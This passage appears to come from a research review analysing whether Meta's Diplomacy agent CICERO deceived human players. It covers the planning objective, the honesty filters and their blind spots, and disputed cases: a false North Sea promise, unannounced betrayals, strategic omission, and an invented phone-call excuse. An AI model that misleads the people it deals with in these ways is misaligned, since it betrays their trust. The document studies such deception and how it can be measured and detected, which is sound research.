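Imitation alone would make CICERO easy to manipulate. In a test position from the supplement, the imitation model gave a 94 percent chance that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the model's prediction changed to an 85 percent chance of Belgium. In human games, players rarely send such thanks without a real agreement, so the model treated the thanks as evidence of one.

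CICERO therefore uses a planning method called piKL, which balances consistency with the dialogue against rationality, as Meta (2022) explains in its announcement. The method assumes that each player wants to maximise

*U* = *u*(*π*) − *λ* · KL(*π* ‖ *τ*).

Here *π* is the player's policy and *u*(*π*) is its expected value given the other players' predicted play. The anchor policy *τ* is the imitation model's prediction of what a person would do after the same conversation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as *π* puts more weight on orders that people rarely give. The number *λ* sets how much this divergence counts.

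In each round of planning, piKL chooses a set of orders *a* with probability proportional to *τ*(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*), where *Q*(*a*) is the average value of those orders in the rounds so far. It then averages the policies from 256 rounds. Suppose people in some position give orders A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent, and B's average value is 0.01 higher. The table shows how often a player would choose B in one such round.

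| *λ* | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 23% |
| 0.001 | Over 99.9% |

It is unclear how closely a given opponent will follow human habits, so CICERO predicts each one's moves using a mixture of six values of *λ* between 0.001 and 0.3. Meta also applied this kind of penalty during self-play because earlier Diplomacy agents trained without human data had played badly with people.

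In a Q&A on Reddit, the team's account MetaAI_Official explained that CICERO always tries to maximise its own score, with a penalty for departing from human-like play. Neither part of this objective concerns truth, so whatever honesty CICERO has must come from how it turns its plans into messages, and from imitating any tendency of human players to keep their word.

### Labelling messages as if their writers were sincere

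The language model had to learn how messages relate to plans, but the data from human games contained only messages and final orders. For example, a human player of England might offer to support France's move into Belgium and then attack Belgium. If Meta had labelled that offer with England's actual orders, the language model would have learned to write offers of support while planning attacks.

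Meta labelled each message with the orders its writer would probably have given if the message was sincere. To find these orders, it trained a separate model to predict orders from conversations, leaving out turns in which someone had probably lied. It estimated how likely players were to start the next turn with messages such as "you lied to me last turn", and dropped the 5 percent of turns with the highest estimates. Before the model predicted the orders behind a message, Meta added a made-up exchange in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders. This made the model treat the plan under discussion as settled.

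The team checked the labels against 194 messages its members had labelled by hand. The predicted orders included the hand-labelled ones for 97 percent of the messages, compared with 77 percent for a simpler model. Leaving out the suspicious turns accounted for the last 4 percentage points of the improvement, or about eight messages. The test measures whether the labels capture what a message proposes, not how many lies remained in the training data. Dropping a fixed 5 percent of turns would have left many lies in if people lied more often than that.

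### Writing from the real plan

During play, CICERO gives its language model the orders it currently intends to submit. Meta could instead have had the planner search for whatever false plan would draw the most useful response from another player, and the language model would have written messages to match. Bakhtin and colleagues write that using the real plan maximises CICERO's honesty and its ability to coordinate, but risks telling a player which of their territories it is about to attack.

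Two expert players on the team rated messages for 126 situations without knowing which version of the language model had written them. They judged 93 percent of messages consistent with the plan when the model received the intent, and 83 percent when it received only the board and the conversation. Inconsistent messages were probably rarer in ordinary play, because the experts had picked the situations for being interesting and rated the messages before any filtering.

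### Blocking messages that contradict the plan

To catch the remaining mismatches, Meta used the same kind of model that predicts orders from conversations. The model computes the probability of CICERO's planned orders with and without the candidate message added to the conversation. If the message makes those orders noticeably less likely, CICERO doesn't send it. For example, a promise to leave Belgium alone should lower the probability of an attack on Belgium.

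Meta tuned this filter on 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of CICERO had played against people. Only 20 of them contradicted the plan. The filter blocked 13 of these (65 percent) and 24 percent of the rest, so about 19 in 20 of the messages it blocked did not contradict the plan. Filtering reduced the share of messages that contradicted the plan from 2.0 percent to about 0.9 percent. If that rate had held in the league, CICERO would have sent slightly more than one such message per game.

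With so few examples, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 43 to 82 percent. The measured rate may also be too high, because Meta chose the filter's threshold using the same messages.

The threshold may also have made the filter weakest against the most surprising attacks. Meta set it at a drop of 0.005, which, based on the supplement, seems to be a difference in probability. If so, the filter could never block a message when the planned orders started with a probability below 0.005, because their probability could not fall that far. The model would assign a very low probability to an attack on a close ally after a friendly conversation. If that probability were 0.004, a message promising peace could lower it to almost zero and still pass.

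Meta also checked whether the filter was blocking lies that would have helped CICERO. A Diplomacy expert reviewed five games between copies of the program and found no such case.

### Plans that change after a promise

These measures connect each message to CICERO's plan at the time of writing, but the system doesn't require its final orders to match its earlier messages. Playing as France, CICERO might tell England early in a turn that its fleet will stay out of the Channel, and plan to keep it out. A few minutes later, Germany makes a better offer, and the planner sends the fleet in. Any new message to England would start from the new plan, but CICERO doesn't have to send one.

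Posting on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, the team acknowledged that CICERO doesn't always follow through on what it has discussed, because it may change its planned moves, but said that it doesn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Some of CICERO's published conversations have since led to a dispute over that claim.

Meta's changes for fast games could have made such mismatches more common. To keep up with five-minute negotiations, Meta ran a separate machine for each conversation and another to update the orders. The machine handling the conversation with England restarted its computation when England wrote, but not when Germany did, so a message to England could be slightly out of date when CICERO sent it. CICERO also reused a stored intent for several outgoing messages if no new messages had arrived. Since the machines ran independently, they may sometimes have had different plans at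 the same time, though Bakhtin and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

CICERO's promises about later turns are even less tied to its plans, because its planner chooses orders only for the current turn. For later turns, up to and including the next round of movement, the intent contains the orders that the imitation model predicts are most likely to follow the current plan. Bakhtin and colleagues did this to save time, reasoning that the best future orders depend too much on how the board will look. If CICERO tells Austria that it will help against Turkey next spring, the promise is based on a prediction of what a person in its position would do. When spring comes, the planner chooses again and may pick different orders.

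### What CICERO leaves out

A program that bases its messages on its real plan will sometimes warn the players it plans to attack. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to announcing that you are about to play rock in rock-paper-scissors. To prevent such warnings, they added a filter that estimates how each message would affect CICERO's prospects.

For each of eight candidate messages, the filter predicts how the recipient would play after reading it, then calculates how well CICERO's planned orders would do against that response. If the best and worst scores differ by more than a set threshold, CICERO discards the bottom three messages and picks at random from the rest. Meta set the threshold so that this would happen about 15 percent of the time. If CICERO plans to invade Denmark, for example, a message mentioning the invasion would score badly because it would lead Germany to defend Denmark.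 A vague message about Russia would score better, and it could mislead Germany without containing anything false.

Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who helped develop CICERO, remembers a stronger effect. In Dharna and colleagues' account, he says that when CICERO was about to attack a player, it generated honest messages, the strategic filter rejected all of them, and CICERO went silent. But the filter described in the supplement discards three of every eight candidates, so it couldn't have silenced CICERO by itself. Zijlstra may be describing an earlier version or the combined effect of several filters. The checks for nonsense alone removed 53 percent of messages in the league, and they may have rejected honest announcements of an attack, which people rarely write, especially often.

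The rules for starting conversations could also have produced this silence. In the first two years of a game, CICERO tried to write to everyone each turn. After that, it made a special effort to contact a player only if its initial plan involved helping them, receiving their help or attacking a common enemy. Otherwise, a model trained on human habits, with no access to CICERO's plan, determined whether it wrote. CICERO was therefore less likely to write to a player it intended to attack than to one it intended to help. Goff described a similar but milder tendency, telling Vice that CICERO tended not to volunteer information but would usually answer a specific question honestly.

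Zijlstra also recalls that after CICERO had gone silent on a player it was still working with, it often opened the next round of talks by apologising for not having seen their message in time and claiming that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often accepted this. He thinks CICERO picked up the excuse from human games, where people use it after a gap in the conversation. He gives no count, but his account fits CICERO's design. Its intents contain only current and future orders, so the honesty measures have nothing to check a false statement about the past against. Meta did block about 100 words and phrases that tended to introduce invented facts, such as "timezone" and "internet", but such a list can't cover every excuse.

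### Lost trust

Most human players would hesitate before breaking a promise because the other player may refuse to deal with them again. Bakhtin and colleagues write that CICERO's planner, by contrast, considers dialogue only in terms of the current turn's orders and doesn't model how its messages might affect relationships over a whole game.

The value function could still reflect some of the disadvantages of an attack, because Meta trained it on play that stays close to human habits, and people tend to fight back when invaded. But its input includes only the board and recent orders, not the conversations. If France takes Belgium from England in two otherwise identical games, having promised not to in only one of them, the value function gives both positions the same value, even though England has more reason to distrust France in the game with the promise.

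Before it breaks a contract, Kramár and colleagues' Learned Deviator checks how strongly other players could retaliate. CICERO has no such step. After a betrayal, its conversation with the victim may well change what the imitation model predicts the victim will do, so CICERO can respond to the loss of trust afterward, but it doesn't count that loss when deciding whether to attack.

### How much a promise weighs

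When CICERO chooses its orders, a promise can still make a difference through the bonus for orders that fit the conversation. CICERO picks the set of orders *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + 0.003 · log *τ*(*a*),

where *u*(*a*) is the expected value of the orders and *τ*(*a*) is the probability that a person would give them after the same conversation. This is the planning objective from before, applied to a player who chooses one set of orders for certain. For such a player, the KL penalty is simply −log *τ*(*a*).

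Suppose the promised orders have a probability of 0.90 and a betrayal has a probability of 0.01. The betrayal wins if its extra value is greater than

0.003 × (log 0.90 − log 0.01) = 0.003 × (−0.105 + 4.605) ≈ 0.0135.

Values in CICERO are expected shares of the final score. According to the supplement, the maximum is 1 and the average player gets one seventh, or about 0.143. A gain of 0.0135 is therefore a little over one percentage point of the final score and less than a tenth of an average player's share.

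In Meta's games, if nobody won outright, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their final number of supply centres. Suppose CICERO is on course to finish with 6 centres and the other players with 6, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4. Its share would be 36/170, or 0.212. If it took one more centre from a player with 4, its share would be 49/176, or 0.278. The extra centre would add about 0.067, five times the gain needed for CICERO to break its promise. CICERO would therefore break the promise if doing so raised its chance of finishing with the extra centre by slightly more than 20 percentage points.

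The table repeats the calculation for other betrayals, with the promised orders still at 0.90.

| Probability of the betrayal | Extra value needed | Equivalent rise in the chance of one more centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0066 | 10 points |
| 0.01 | 0.0135 | 20 points |
| 0.001 | 0.0204 | 31 points |
| 0.0001 | 0.0273 | 41 points |

Because the rule uses a logarithm, making a betrayal ten times less likely raises the required gain by only 0.007. A very firm promise therefore protects an ally only slightly better than a casual one. However, CICERO chooses only from the 35 sets of orders it kept for itself, so it cannot choose a betrayal whose probability under the imitation model is too low to make the list.

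Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, which is useful because few full sets of orders reach 0.90. A player with six units can usually keep a promise about one of them with many different sets of orders, and the probability is spread over all of them. In a real position, one would compare the best set of orders that keeps the promise with the best set that breaks it.

The bonus also rewards human-like behaviour, whether or not it is honest. Bakhtin and colleagues removed suspected lies from the training data of the model that labels messages, but they do not describe doing the same for the model that supplies *τ*. If people in a certain position usually make a friendly promise and then attack, *τ* will be high for the attack, and the bonus will favour breaking the promise.

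CICERO also models many other players as more constrained by their conversations than it is. With the same probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01, a player modelled with *λ* = 0.3 would need to gain 1.35 from betrayal before it became the more likely choice, which is impossible because the maximum score is 1. Five of the six values CICERO uses for other players are higher than its own 0.003, one of them only slightly. Bakhtin and colleagues chose a low value for CICERO so that it could depart from the most human-like orders when those were poor.

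They also multiplied *λ* by ten on the first turn, partly so that CICERO itself would play a more human range of openings. If this increase also applied to the final choice, a betrayal on that turn would need a gain of 0.135, almost an average player's whole score. From the second turn on, the required gain would be small again. They also raised *λ* in positions where the outcome was especially uncertain, but the supplement describes this second increase only for the planner's predictions, so it may not have affected the final choice.

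### The 2022 league

CICERO played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, sending 5,277 messages. Its mean score was 25.8 percent, about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3 percent. Its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 percent, which follows from CICERO's score because the seven scores in each game add up to 100 percent.

CICERO ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game. Of the 19 who played at least five games, only one did better, averaging 35.1 percent over 11 games. CICERO also won an eight-game tournament within the league. Its opponents had not been told they were facing a program, and none of their messages during play suggested that they had noticed.

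The league can't show whether honesty contributed to these scores, because Meta didn't enter a less honest version. The supplement reports simulations with a version that had neither intents nor filters. Against six ordinary copies of CICERO, it scored 14.5 percent, almost exactly an equal share for one of seven players. Against six agents that only imitated people, it scored 35.5 percent, slightly more than the 32.0 percent CICERO scored against the same agents. But Bakhtin and colleagues found that these imitation agents responded mainly to how many messages they received, and a version without filters sends more messages. The simulations therefore neither support nor refute Goff's claim that CICERO plays better when it doesn't lie.

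It is also unclear how much CICERO's messages affect its results. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of CICERO, in which three of the seven players could send messages. Sending messages about moves gained players about 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages from old games, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 supply centres. The games included no human players, who may respond to messages differently.

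Jonathan May, one of Wongkamjan's co-authors, goes further in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), where he calls what CICERO says over the course of a game "garbage" that doesn't reflect what it is doing. That seems too strong for individual messages, since Meta's experts found that 93 percent of them matched the plan even before filtering. It is more plausible for whole conversations, because CICERO's plan may have changed between an early message and the orders it submits.

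General-purpose language models now play the full game as well. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) used one model to pick out the promises these players made and another to check them against their next orders. The players broke promises to support or attack more often than other kinds of promises.

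## Whether CICERO lied to its allies

Meta's paper on CICERO describes the program as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, who worked on CICERO and had led the 2017 study of bargaining agents, made a stronger claim on Twitter. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* (December 2022) quotes him as writing that CICERO is "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that all its messages match its current plans, but that "sometimes it changes its mind".

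Lewis's "all" is too strong even on Meta's own evidence. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, and their filter test suggests a rate of slightly under 1 percent.

In August 2023, Park and colleagues rejected both claims and called CICERO "an expert liar". They say they found numerous examples of deception in the published games, and they present four. They quote Lewis's words about backstabbing but omit his remark about changes of mind, although they answer that defence in one of the four cases.

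When CICERO tells another player something false, there are three likely explanations. It may have made an honest promise and then changed its plan. It may have sent a message that contradicted its plan at the time. Or the message may have been about something the plan doesn't cover, and the language model imitated what people say in that situation. Readers often can't tell which explanation is right from the transcript alone.

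### The promise about the North Sea

The most serious case comes from game 438141, in which CICERO played France. It discussed an invasion of the North Sea with Germany and asked which of them should make the move. It then promised to help England defend the North Sea if anyone invaded. Finally, it told Germany to go ahead and added that England believed it had French support.

Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that the betrayal of England can't have been a change of plan, because CICERO planned it with Germany before making its agreement with England.

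CICERO's earlier messages to Germany are much weaker evidence of what it was planning when it wrote to England than they would be if a person had sent them. A person who arranges an attack and promises five minutes later to defend the victim probably still intends to attack. But CICERO works out its orders again after every message, keeping the conversations but not the previous plan.

Even so, the change-of-mind defence requires CICERO to have changed its plan twice, dropping the attack before making the promise and returning to it before writing to Germany again. This could happen if the two plans were almost equally good for France. If England asked for support, for example, the imitation model would assign French support a higher probability. That would add only slightly to the score of supporting England in CICERO's final choice, but it could be enough to break a near tie. A message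 from Germany could then have reversed the choice. If attacking was clearly better, two changes in such a short time are much less plausible.

CICERO may also have had both plans at once, since separate machines handled its conversations with England and Germany.

The remaining possibility is that the promise contradicted the plan from the start. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the language model's input includes CICERO's messages with all six other players, so the model could use the exchange with Germany when writing to England. Human players who have just arranged an attack sometimes reassure the victim. Meta's honesty measures made such lies rarer but could not prevent them all.

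The final message to Germany shows that the language model could use the promise to England when writing to Germany, but not that CICERO made the promise in order to create England's false belief. The message looks the most damning because it describes that belief, but a human conspirator would also mention such a promise, whatever the original reason for it.

CICERO could still have exploited the false belief. When it plans an attack with an ally, it predicts the victim's moves by taking into account that the victim may not know about the attack. Once the promise had reassured England, the planner could have predicted a weaker defence and rated the attack more highly. In that case the promise would have helped cause the betrayal, even if it was honest when CICERO made it.

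### The records that would settle it

To keep its promise that turn, France had to order a unit to support England in the North Sea before it could see whether anyone invaded. The most useful record would therefore be CICERO's intent behind the promise.

| CICERO's planned orders when it wrote to England | What they would show |
|---|---|
| Support for England in the North Sea | The promise was honest, and the plan changed later |
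| No support for England | The promise was false when CICERO sent it |
| Support on the machine writing to England, but not on the one writing to Germany | CICERO had two conflicting plans |

If the promise was about a later turn, the intent would not show whether CICERO lied, because the intent would contain only the imitation model's prediction for that turn.

A promise that was false when sent could still be a mistake by the language model. To establish premeditation, researchers would also need to know why CICERO chose that message. The best evidence would be the scores its strategic filter gave the candidate messages. Suppose CICERO was planning to abandon England, and the false promise scored well because it would leave the North Sea poorly defended. The filter would then have favoured the promise for its misleading effect, which comes close to the causal definition's condition on intention.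 However, the selection would be fairly weak, since the filter removes only the worst candidates.

Park and colleagues report neither CICERO's intents nor its filter scores. One of them, Michael Chen, ran "fact-finding experiments on CICERO", according to their contribution statement, but the survey doesn't describe any that recovered what CICERO planned to do when it made the promise.

Researchers could try to reconstruct what CICERO planned to do when it promised to support England. In its public question session, MetaAI_Official said that Meta had released the code and the model files. Researchers could give CICERO the same board and the same messages up to the promise, then run the planner a few hundred times. The promise was probably honest if nearly every run included support for England, and probably false when sent if almost none did.

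The reconstruction would have gaps. The title of the published game record mentions only CICERO's dialogue with England, Germany and Russia, so messages from the other three players may be missing, and any of them could have changed the plan. The exact timing of each machine's calculations would also be hard to reproduce.

The published evidence clearly shows that CICERO misled England, but it does not prove that CICERO planned the deception in advance. It seems no more likely that CICERO quickly changed its plan twice than that it sent a single false message that got past the filter.

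### The demilitarised zone

In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area both players promise to keep their units out of. It then quickly proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Park and colleagues class this as betrayal, not premeditated deception.

A change of plan explains this case well, because the promise came first and the explanation requires only one change. The agreement may also have been based on little planning, since players usually expect a demilitarised zone to last for several turns and CICERO's planner had chosen orders for only one.

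CICERO then approached Germany without telling England that the agreement was off, and the change-of-mind defence doesn't cover that omission. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* points out that CICERO can state its plan, change it seconds later and carry on the conversation without mentioning the change. A person who did this to gain an advantage would be deceiving the other player from that moment on, even if the original promise was sincere.

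Meta's strategic filter and its rules for starting conversations both made this silence more likely. On the day CICERO was released, Noam Brown, one of its developers, said in Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* that "deception exists on a spectrum", that the team was filtering out the most extreme forms, and that the bot would sometimes strategically leave out information.

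Park and colleagues also write that CICERO "systematically betrayed its allies" when alliances no longer helped it win. One broken agreement cannot establish a systematic pattern, and they don't report how many agreements CICERO made, how many it kept, or how often human players in the same games broke theirs.

### Austria's attack on Russia

In another game, CICERO played Austria and had a non-aggression agreement with the human playing Russia, but attacked anyway. When Russia asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to take guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria.

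The attack could easily have been a change of plan, because a non-aggression agreement covers future turns and CICERO makes a new plan for each one. Finding out whether it was already planning to attack when it last reassured Russia would require the intent behind that message.

Park and colleagues describe the reply as CICERO explaining its deception, but CICERO keeps no record of its reasons that the language model could use. Bakhtin and colleagues list CICERO's explanations of its own actions among the things that the intents used to guide its messages could not properly control. The reply is therefore best read as an imitation of what human players say after an attack.

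The language model's explanation of the attack might still have been correct, if only by chance. CICERO's planner may have given a high probability to a Russian attack on Austria, in which case CICERO's own attack could have been partly defensive. The planner's predictions for Russia on the turn of the attack would show whether it expected one.

CICERO can also give a doubtful reason for a move that it reports truthfully. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* describes a game in which CICERO, playing Turkey, told a human player that it would move a fleet to the Black Sea to support the human's move into Romania. But Turkey was already supporting that move from Bulgaria. The analysis suggests that the fleet's real purpose was to threaten the human, although the game ended before any attack. The honesty measures compare messages with planned moves, so a message that reports a move truthfully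 can pass even if the reason it gives is false.

### The phone call

CICERO's most obvious falsehood was about why it had been absent from a game, not about its moves. While it was playing France, its computers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, CICERO answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

The phone call excuse was almost certainly imitation. CICERO's language model learned from people who sometimes miss part of a game because of a phone call, and its intents contained no information about the outage. A change of plan could not explain the excuse, because it was false from the start. Like the apologies for missed messages that Markus Zijlstra remembers, it was about something the honesty measures did not check.

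Park and colleagues call CICERO's excuse about an invented girlfriend a "bald-faced lie" and suggest that it may have helped CICERO by making it seem human and so more trustworthy. That is possible, but there is no evidence that CICERO produced the excuse for that reason. Meta had chosen not to tell the players that they were facing a program. The excuse helped maintain that concealment, which was the researchers' decision rather than something CICERO had learned to do.

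If a lie has to be something the speaker believes to be false, CICERO's statement about where it had been doesn't clearly qualify, because CICERO had no belief about that. The statement is a better example of how a system can be careful in what it says about its plans but unreliable about everything else.

### How Meta's team defended CICERO

In the Reddit question session on 8 December 2022, MetaAI_Official gave the same change-of-mind defence as Lewis. Andrew Goff, the Diplomacy professional on the team, added that CICERO had "lied" only by accident. He said one could see that it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later.

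Goff had watched CICERO's internal plans during games, which gives his account some weight. But he gave no count, and his explanation doesn't cover messages that already contradicted CICERO's plan when it sent them. The team's answers came eight months before the survey appeared, so they don't address the North Sea case.

Popular Science reported that early versions of CICERO were more deceptive and played quite poorly, and that performance improved once the researchers added filters to make it lie less. Adam Lerer, another developer, wrote that the team had abandoned deception partly because CICERO was bad at judging how much a lie would damage its later cooperation with the victim. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes this remark and asks whether Meta had first tried to make CICERO deceptive. The early versions may instead have lied because they imitated people, without anyone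 intending it.

The same analysis quotes a broader objection from the writer Gwern, who argues that honesty is a property of a whole system, not of its parts. Every message could match CICERO's plan at the time it was sent, while training favoured plans that later "unexpectedly" turn into profitable betrayals. This is a good reason not to infer that a player is honest from the honesty of its messages. It is less persuasive as an account of what CICERO learned, because self-play involved no dialogue and so could not reward a promise for making a later betrayal more profitable. Self-play could still have taught CICERO to value positions from which it can attack a neighbour, whatever it had promised that neighbour.

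### How often CICERO broke its commitments

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured whether CICERO was less honest than the people it played, which individual transcripts can't show. They used 24 new games, in which humans filled 69 places and copies of CICERO filled the other 99. The humans knew they would face a program. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false.

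To find broken commitments, the researchers used a parser, a program that turns an English sentence into a structured description of its meaning. A detector then compared the moves promised in a message with the sender's final orders. The table shows the results for messages received by humans.

| Sender | Messages | Broken commitments | Perceived lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | 1,005 (14.4%) |
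| Human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 162 (7.1%) |

Per message, CICERO broke commitments about half as often as humans did with each other, but humans thought it was lying twice as often.

The players' suspicions are poor evidence of actual lies. Of the 2,276 messages between humans, senders marked 45 as lies and recipients marked 162, but only five were marked by both. Random guessing would have produced about three.

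In a survey after the games, 45 percent of responses agreed that human players communicated transparently, compared with 17 percent for the AI players. People may have distrusted CICERO because they knew a program was playing and usually worked out which players it controlled. Its messages could also seem unreliable even when they broke no specific promise. Jonathan May told USC Viterbi that CICERO repeats things Diplomacy players have said before.

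Diplomacy players also judge lies by more than the literal words. The veteran player Edi Birsan writes that the perception of being lied to matters more than what was said. In one of his examples, England proposes to demilitarise the English Channel and promises to stay out. France answers only, "OK, I understand." If France then moved in, England would probably feel deceived, although France had promised nothing.

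### What the detector misses

The detector makes many mistakes. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 4,792 messages that experts had also judged. Its precision was 0.51, meaning that about half of the messages it flagged were real cases. Its recall was 0.71, meaning that it found about seven in ten of the cases the experts had identified. These figures come from small numbers:

| | Experts saw a lie | Experts saw no lie |
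|---|---|---|
| Detector flagged the message | 20 | 19 |
| Detector did not flag it | 8 | 4,745 |

With so few cases, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.66, and the true recall from 0.53 to 0.85.

If the detector makes the same proportion of errors for both kinds of sender, CICERO's corrected rate is about 0.55 percent and the human rate about 1.1 percent. But the error rates may differ. The parser sometimes wrongly detects a move when a player agrees with a short answer such as "Sure", so whichever side gives more such answers will look less honest than it is. The finding that CICERO broke fewer commitments of this type is fairly plausible, but the exact ratio is not reliable.

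The detector also checks only single moves and goes back no further than the previous message. It missed a human playing Germany who discussed a demilitarised border with France over many messages and then moved into the Ruhr. It also missed false alliance offers that named no particular move.

This affects the comparison with the survey because the detector would probably have missed most of the four cases. The demilitarised zone and the non-aggression agreement were broad understandings, and the phone call involved no move. Only the promise to defend the North Sea clearly corresponds to a specific order.

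The detector also cannot distinguish a change of plan from a promise that was false when made, since in both cases the promised move is missing from the final orders. Humans change their plans too. In one game, a human playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved in.

Wongkamjan and colleagues saved some of CICERO's planned moves, which could help distinguish between the two explanations, but there is only about one set of moves for every eight of CICERO's 20,270 messages. To check a particular promise, researchers would need the moves CICERO was planning when it sent that promise.

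### Why a low rate can hide a decisive betrayal

Meta AI reports that CICERO sent an average of 130 messages per game in the 2022 league. At the rate of 0.76 percent measured in 2024, that would mean about one broken commitment per game. One such commitment is enough to decide a game if it persuades a neighbour to leave a border undefended at the right time.

The percentage is also a share of all messages, including greetings, questions and complaints. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had people annotate 8,878 passages from earlier human games, about half contained no intended move. If one in ten of CICERO's messages contained a promise that the detector could check, 0.76 percent of all messages would be 7.6 percent of those promises.

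DeepMind's Learned Deviator kept more than 99 percent of its contracts but broke the rest when betrayal was most profitable. CICERO is also more likely to break a promise when the gain is large, so its broken promises should do more harm on average than if it broke promises at random.

In game 438141, CICERO finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues write that its repeated deception helped it win. The sequence of events makes this plausible, but CICERO also won 20 of the 24 games in the 2024 study, mostly through strong tactics. Researchers could estimate how much the false promise contributed by replaying the position many times with and without it, using a model of human play for England.

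### Who noticed what, and when

*Science* published Meta's paper online on 22 November 2022, and two of the four cases became public the same day. Emily Dinan, a member of Meta's team, posted the phone-call excuse on Twitter as a joke. Haydn Belfield posted the exchange between Austria and Russia there, and wrote that CICERO seemed to have manipulated or deceived the human player. The dates come from the posts' identification numbers, which appear in the survey's references and include the time of posting.

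Early press coverage was divided. Popular Science put "deceit" in its headline, and USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* reported that CICERO had learned by itself to balance deception and honesty. But in early 2023, Vice wrote that "Cicero does not lie". By then, *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* had concluded that CICERO could withhold information and "kind of lie".

The two cases from game 438141 took longer to come out because someone had to read the game records. Peter Park told Aron, in *AI already ‘skilled’ at deception; should we be worried?*, that Meta's sentence about honesty struck him as "suspiciously rosy and overconfident". He, Chen and Dan Hendrycks began the project as a critique of that claim, and Hendrycks later suggested expanding it into a survey of AI deception. A volunteer converted Meta's game logs into a readable format. The survey appeared in August 2023,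 nine months after Meta's paper, and the journal *Patterns* published Park and colleagues' revised version on 10 May 2024. A month later, Wongkamjan and colleagues released the first measured rates.

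## How readable each system's deception was

People found all four disputed CICERO cases by reading its conversations, although CICERO also computed a list of planned moves on which it based its messages. Most of the other programs also computed something that could have helped expose their deception, but people usually noticed the deception in some other way. The table leaves out the Generals.io agent because nobody has documented a feint by it.

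| System | Stated intent | What developers could log | Did the designers expect it? | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus and Pluribus | No | The probability of each bet with every hand | Yes | Cards shown in play or logged |
| DeepNash | No | Move probabilities and one value per position | Probably, since people bluff in Stratego | Researchers picked examples from its online games |
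| Ataraxos | No | The same, plus simulated continuations | Probably | Strong players' impressions |
| AlphaStar | No | Action probabilities | Not stated | A survey cited a news article, but no specific game |
| Facebook's bargaining agents | No, though they wrote English to their partners | Candidate messages and simulated conversations | They did not program it | Researchers read the conversations |
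| Learned Deviator | No | The value of keeping or breaking each contract | Yes, they wrote the rule for it | Software compared contracts with orders |
| Diplodocus | No | Move probabilities | Not stated | An opponent described one game |
| CICERO | No, though it wrote English to other players | The moves planned when it wrote each message | They tried to prevent lies but expected omissions | Players and researchers read the conversations |

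### Why some programs are easier to check

Poker programs are the easiest to check because there are few possible combinations of hidden cards. Once all five shared cards are on the table, a player can hold any of 1,081 pairs. Pluribus computes how often it would make a given bet with each pair. A developer can combine those probabilities with the same figures for its earlier bets in the hand to work out what share of such bets are bluffs.

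Stratego has far too many possible arrangements to list what DeepNash would do with each one. Its network gives move probabilities only for the pieces it has. To see what it would do with other pieces, a researcher has to change the input and run it again. Each run also covers only the next move. If DeepNash moves a Scout towards an 8, the output doesn't include what it would do if the opponent's Spy approached.

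CICERO's plans are easier to interpret because they consist of named moves. Anyone who knows the rules can compare "fleet to the English Channel" with a promise to stay out of the Channel.

A complete record of past deception doesn't necessarily help an opponent detect the next case. Libratus's professional opponents received logs of its cards every evening. Dharna and colleagues quote an interview in which Noam Brown calls these logs "golden information", since poker players normally see perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held only $100 or $200. The professionals could study all its earlier bets like this, but the next one could still be a bluff or be backed by the best possible hand.

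### Changing the hidden facts

*Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* identified bluffs in logged games with a threshold rule and a statistical rule. Both agents bluffed. The DQN agent, trained by reinforcement learning, bluffed more cautiously than the CFR agent, but its bluffs succeeded more often.

*Poker Arena* (2026), a test of language models at poker, notes that a deliberate bluff and an accidental bet with weak cards can look identical in logs of this kind. It therefore has another language model read the player's reasoning and judge whether the player knew that its hand was weak.

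Researchers can often tell a bluff from an overrated hand without any reasoning to read. They keep the shared cards and the betting the same, change the program's own cards, and record how often it bets with each hand. In many simple versions of poker, the best strategy is to bet the strongest hands and some of the weakest, and to check the ones in between, which might win anyway if both players show their cards. Overrating its cards would not explain why a program bets terrible hands more often than mediocre ones. The Stratego test that changes a piece's rank relies on the same idea.

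### Comparing messages with moves

If a program sends messages, researchers can compare each one with its plan at the time and with its final moves. This distinguishes promises that were false when made from those broken after a later change of plan. The comparison catches contradictions more easily than omissions, but researchers can detect omissions by counting what a player mentions. *Age of LLM* (2026) did this for language models in a two-player war game with fog of war, matching each message with the sender's actions in the same half-turn. The models mentioned building a missile silo much less often than other routine actions and tended to talk about their economies instead, although they announced 48 percent of launches. Nobody had told them to hide the silos. Researchers could similarly compare how often CICERO told players about planned moves that would help them and planned moves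 that would hurt them.

### Flagging offers that are too good to be true

In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues used CICERO's value function to look for lies in other players' messages. Their method, CTRL-D, needs neither the sender's plan nor its final orders, so it can warn the recipient before the turn ends. It works in three steps:

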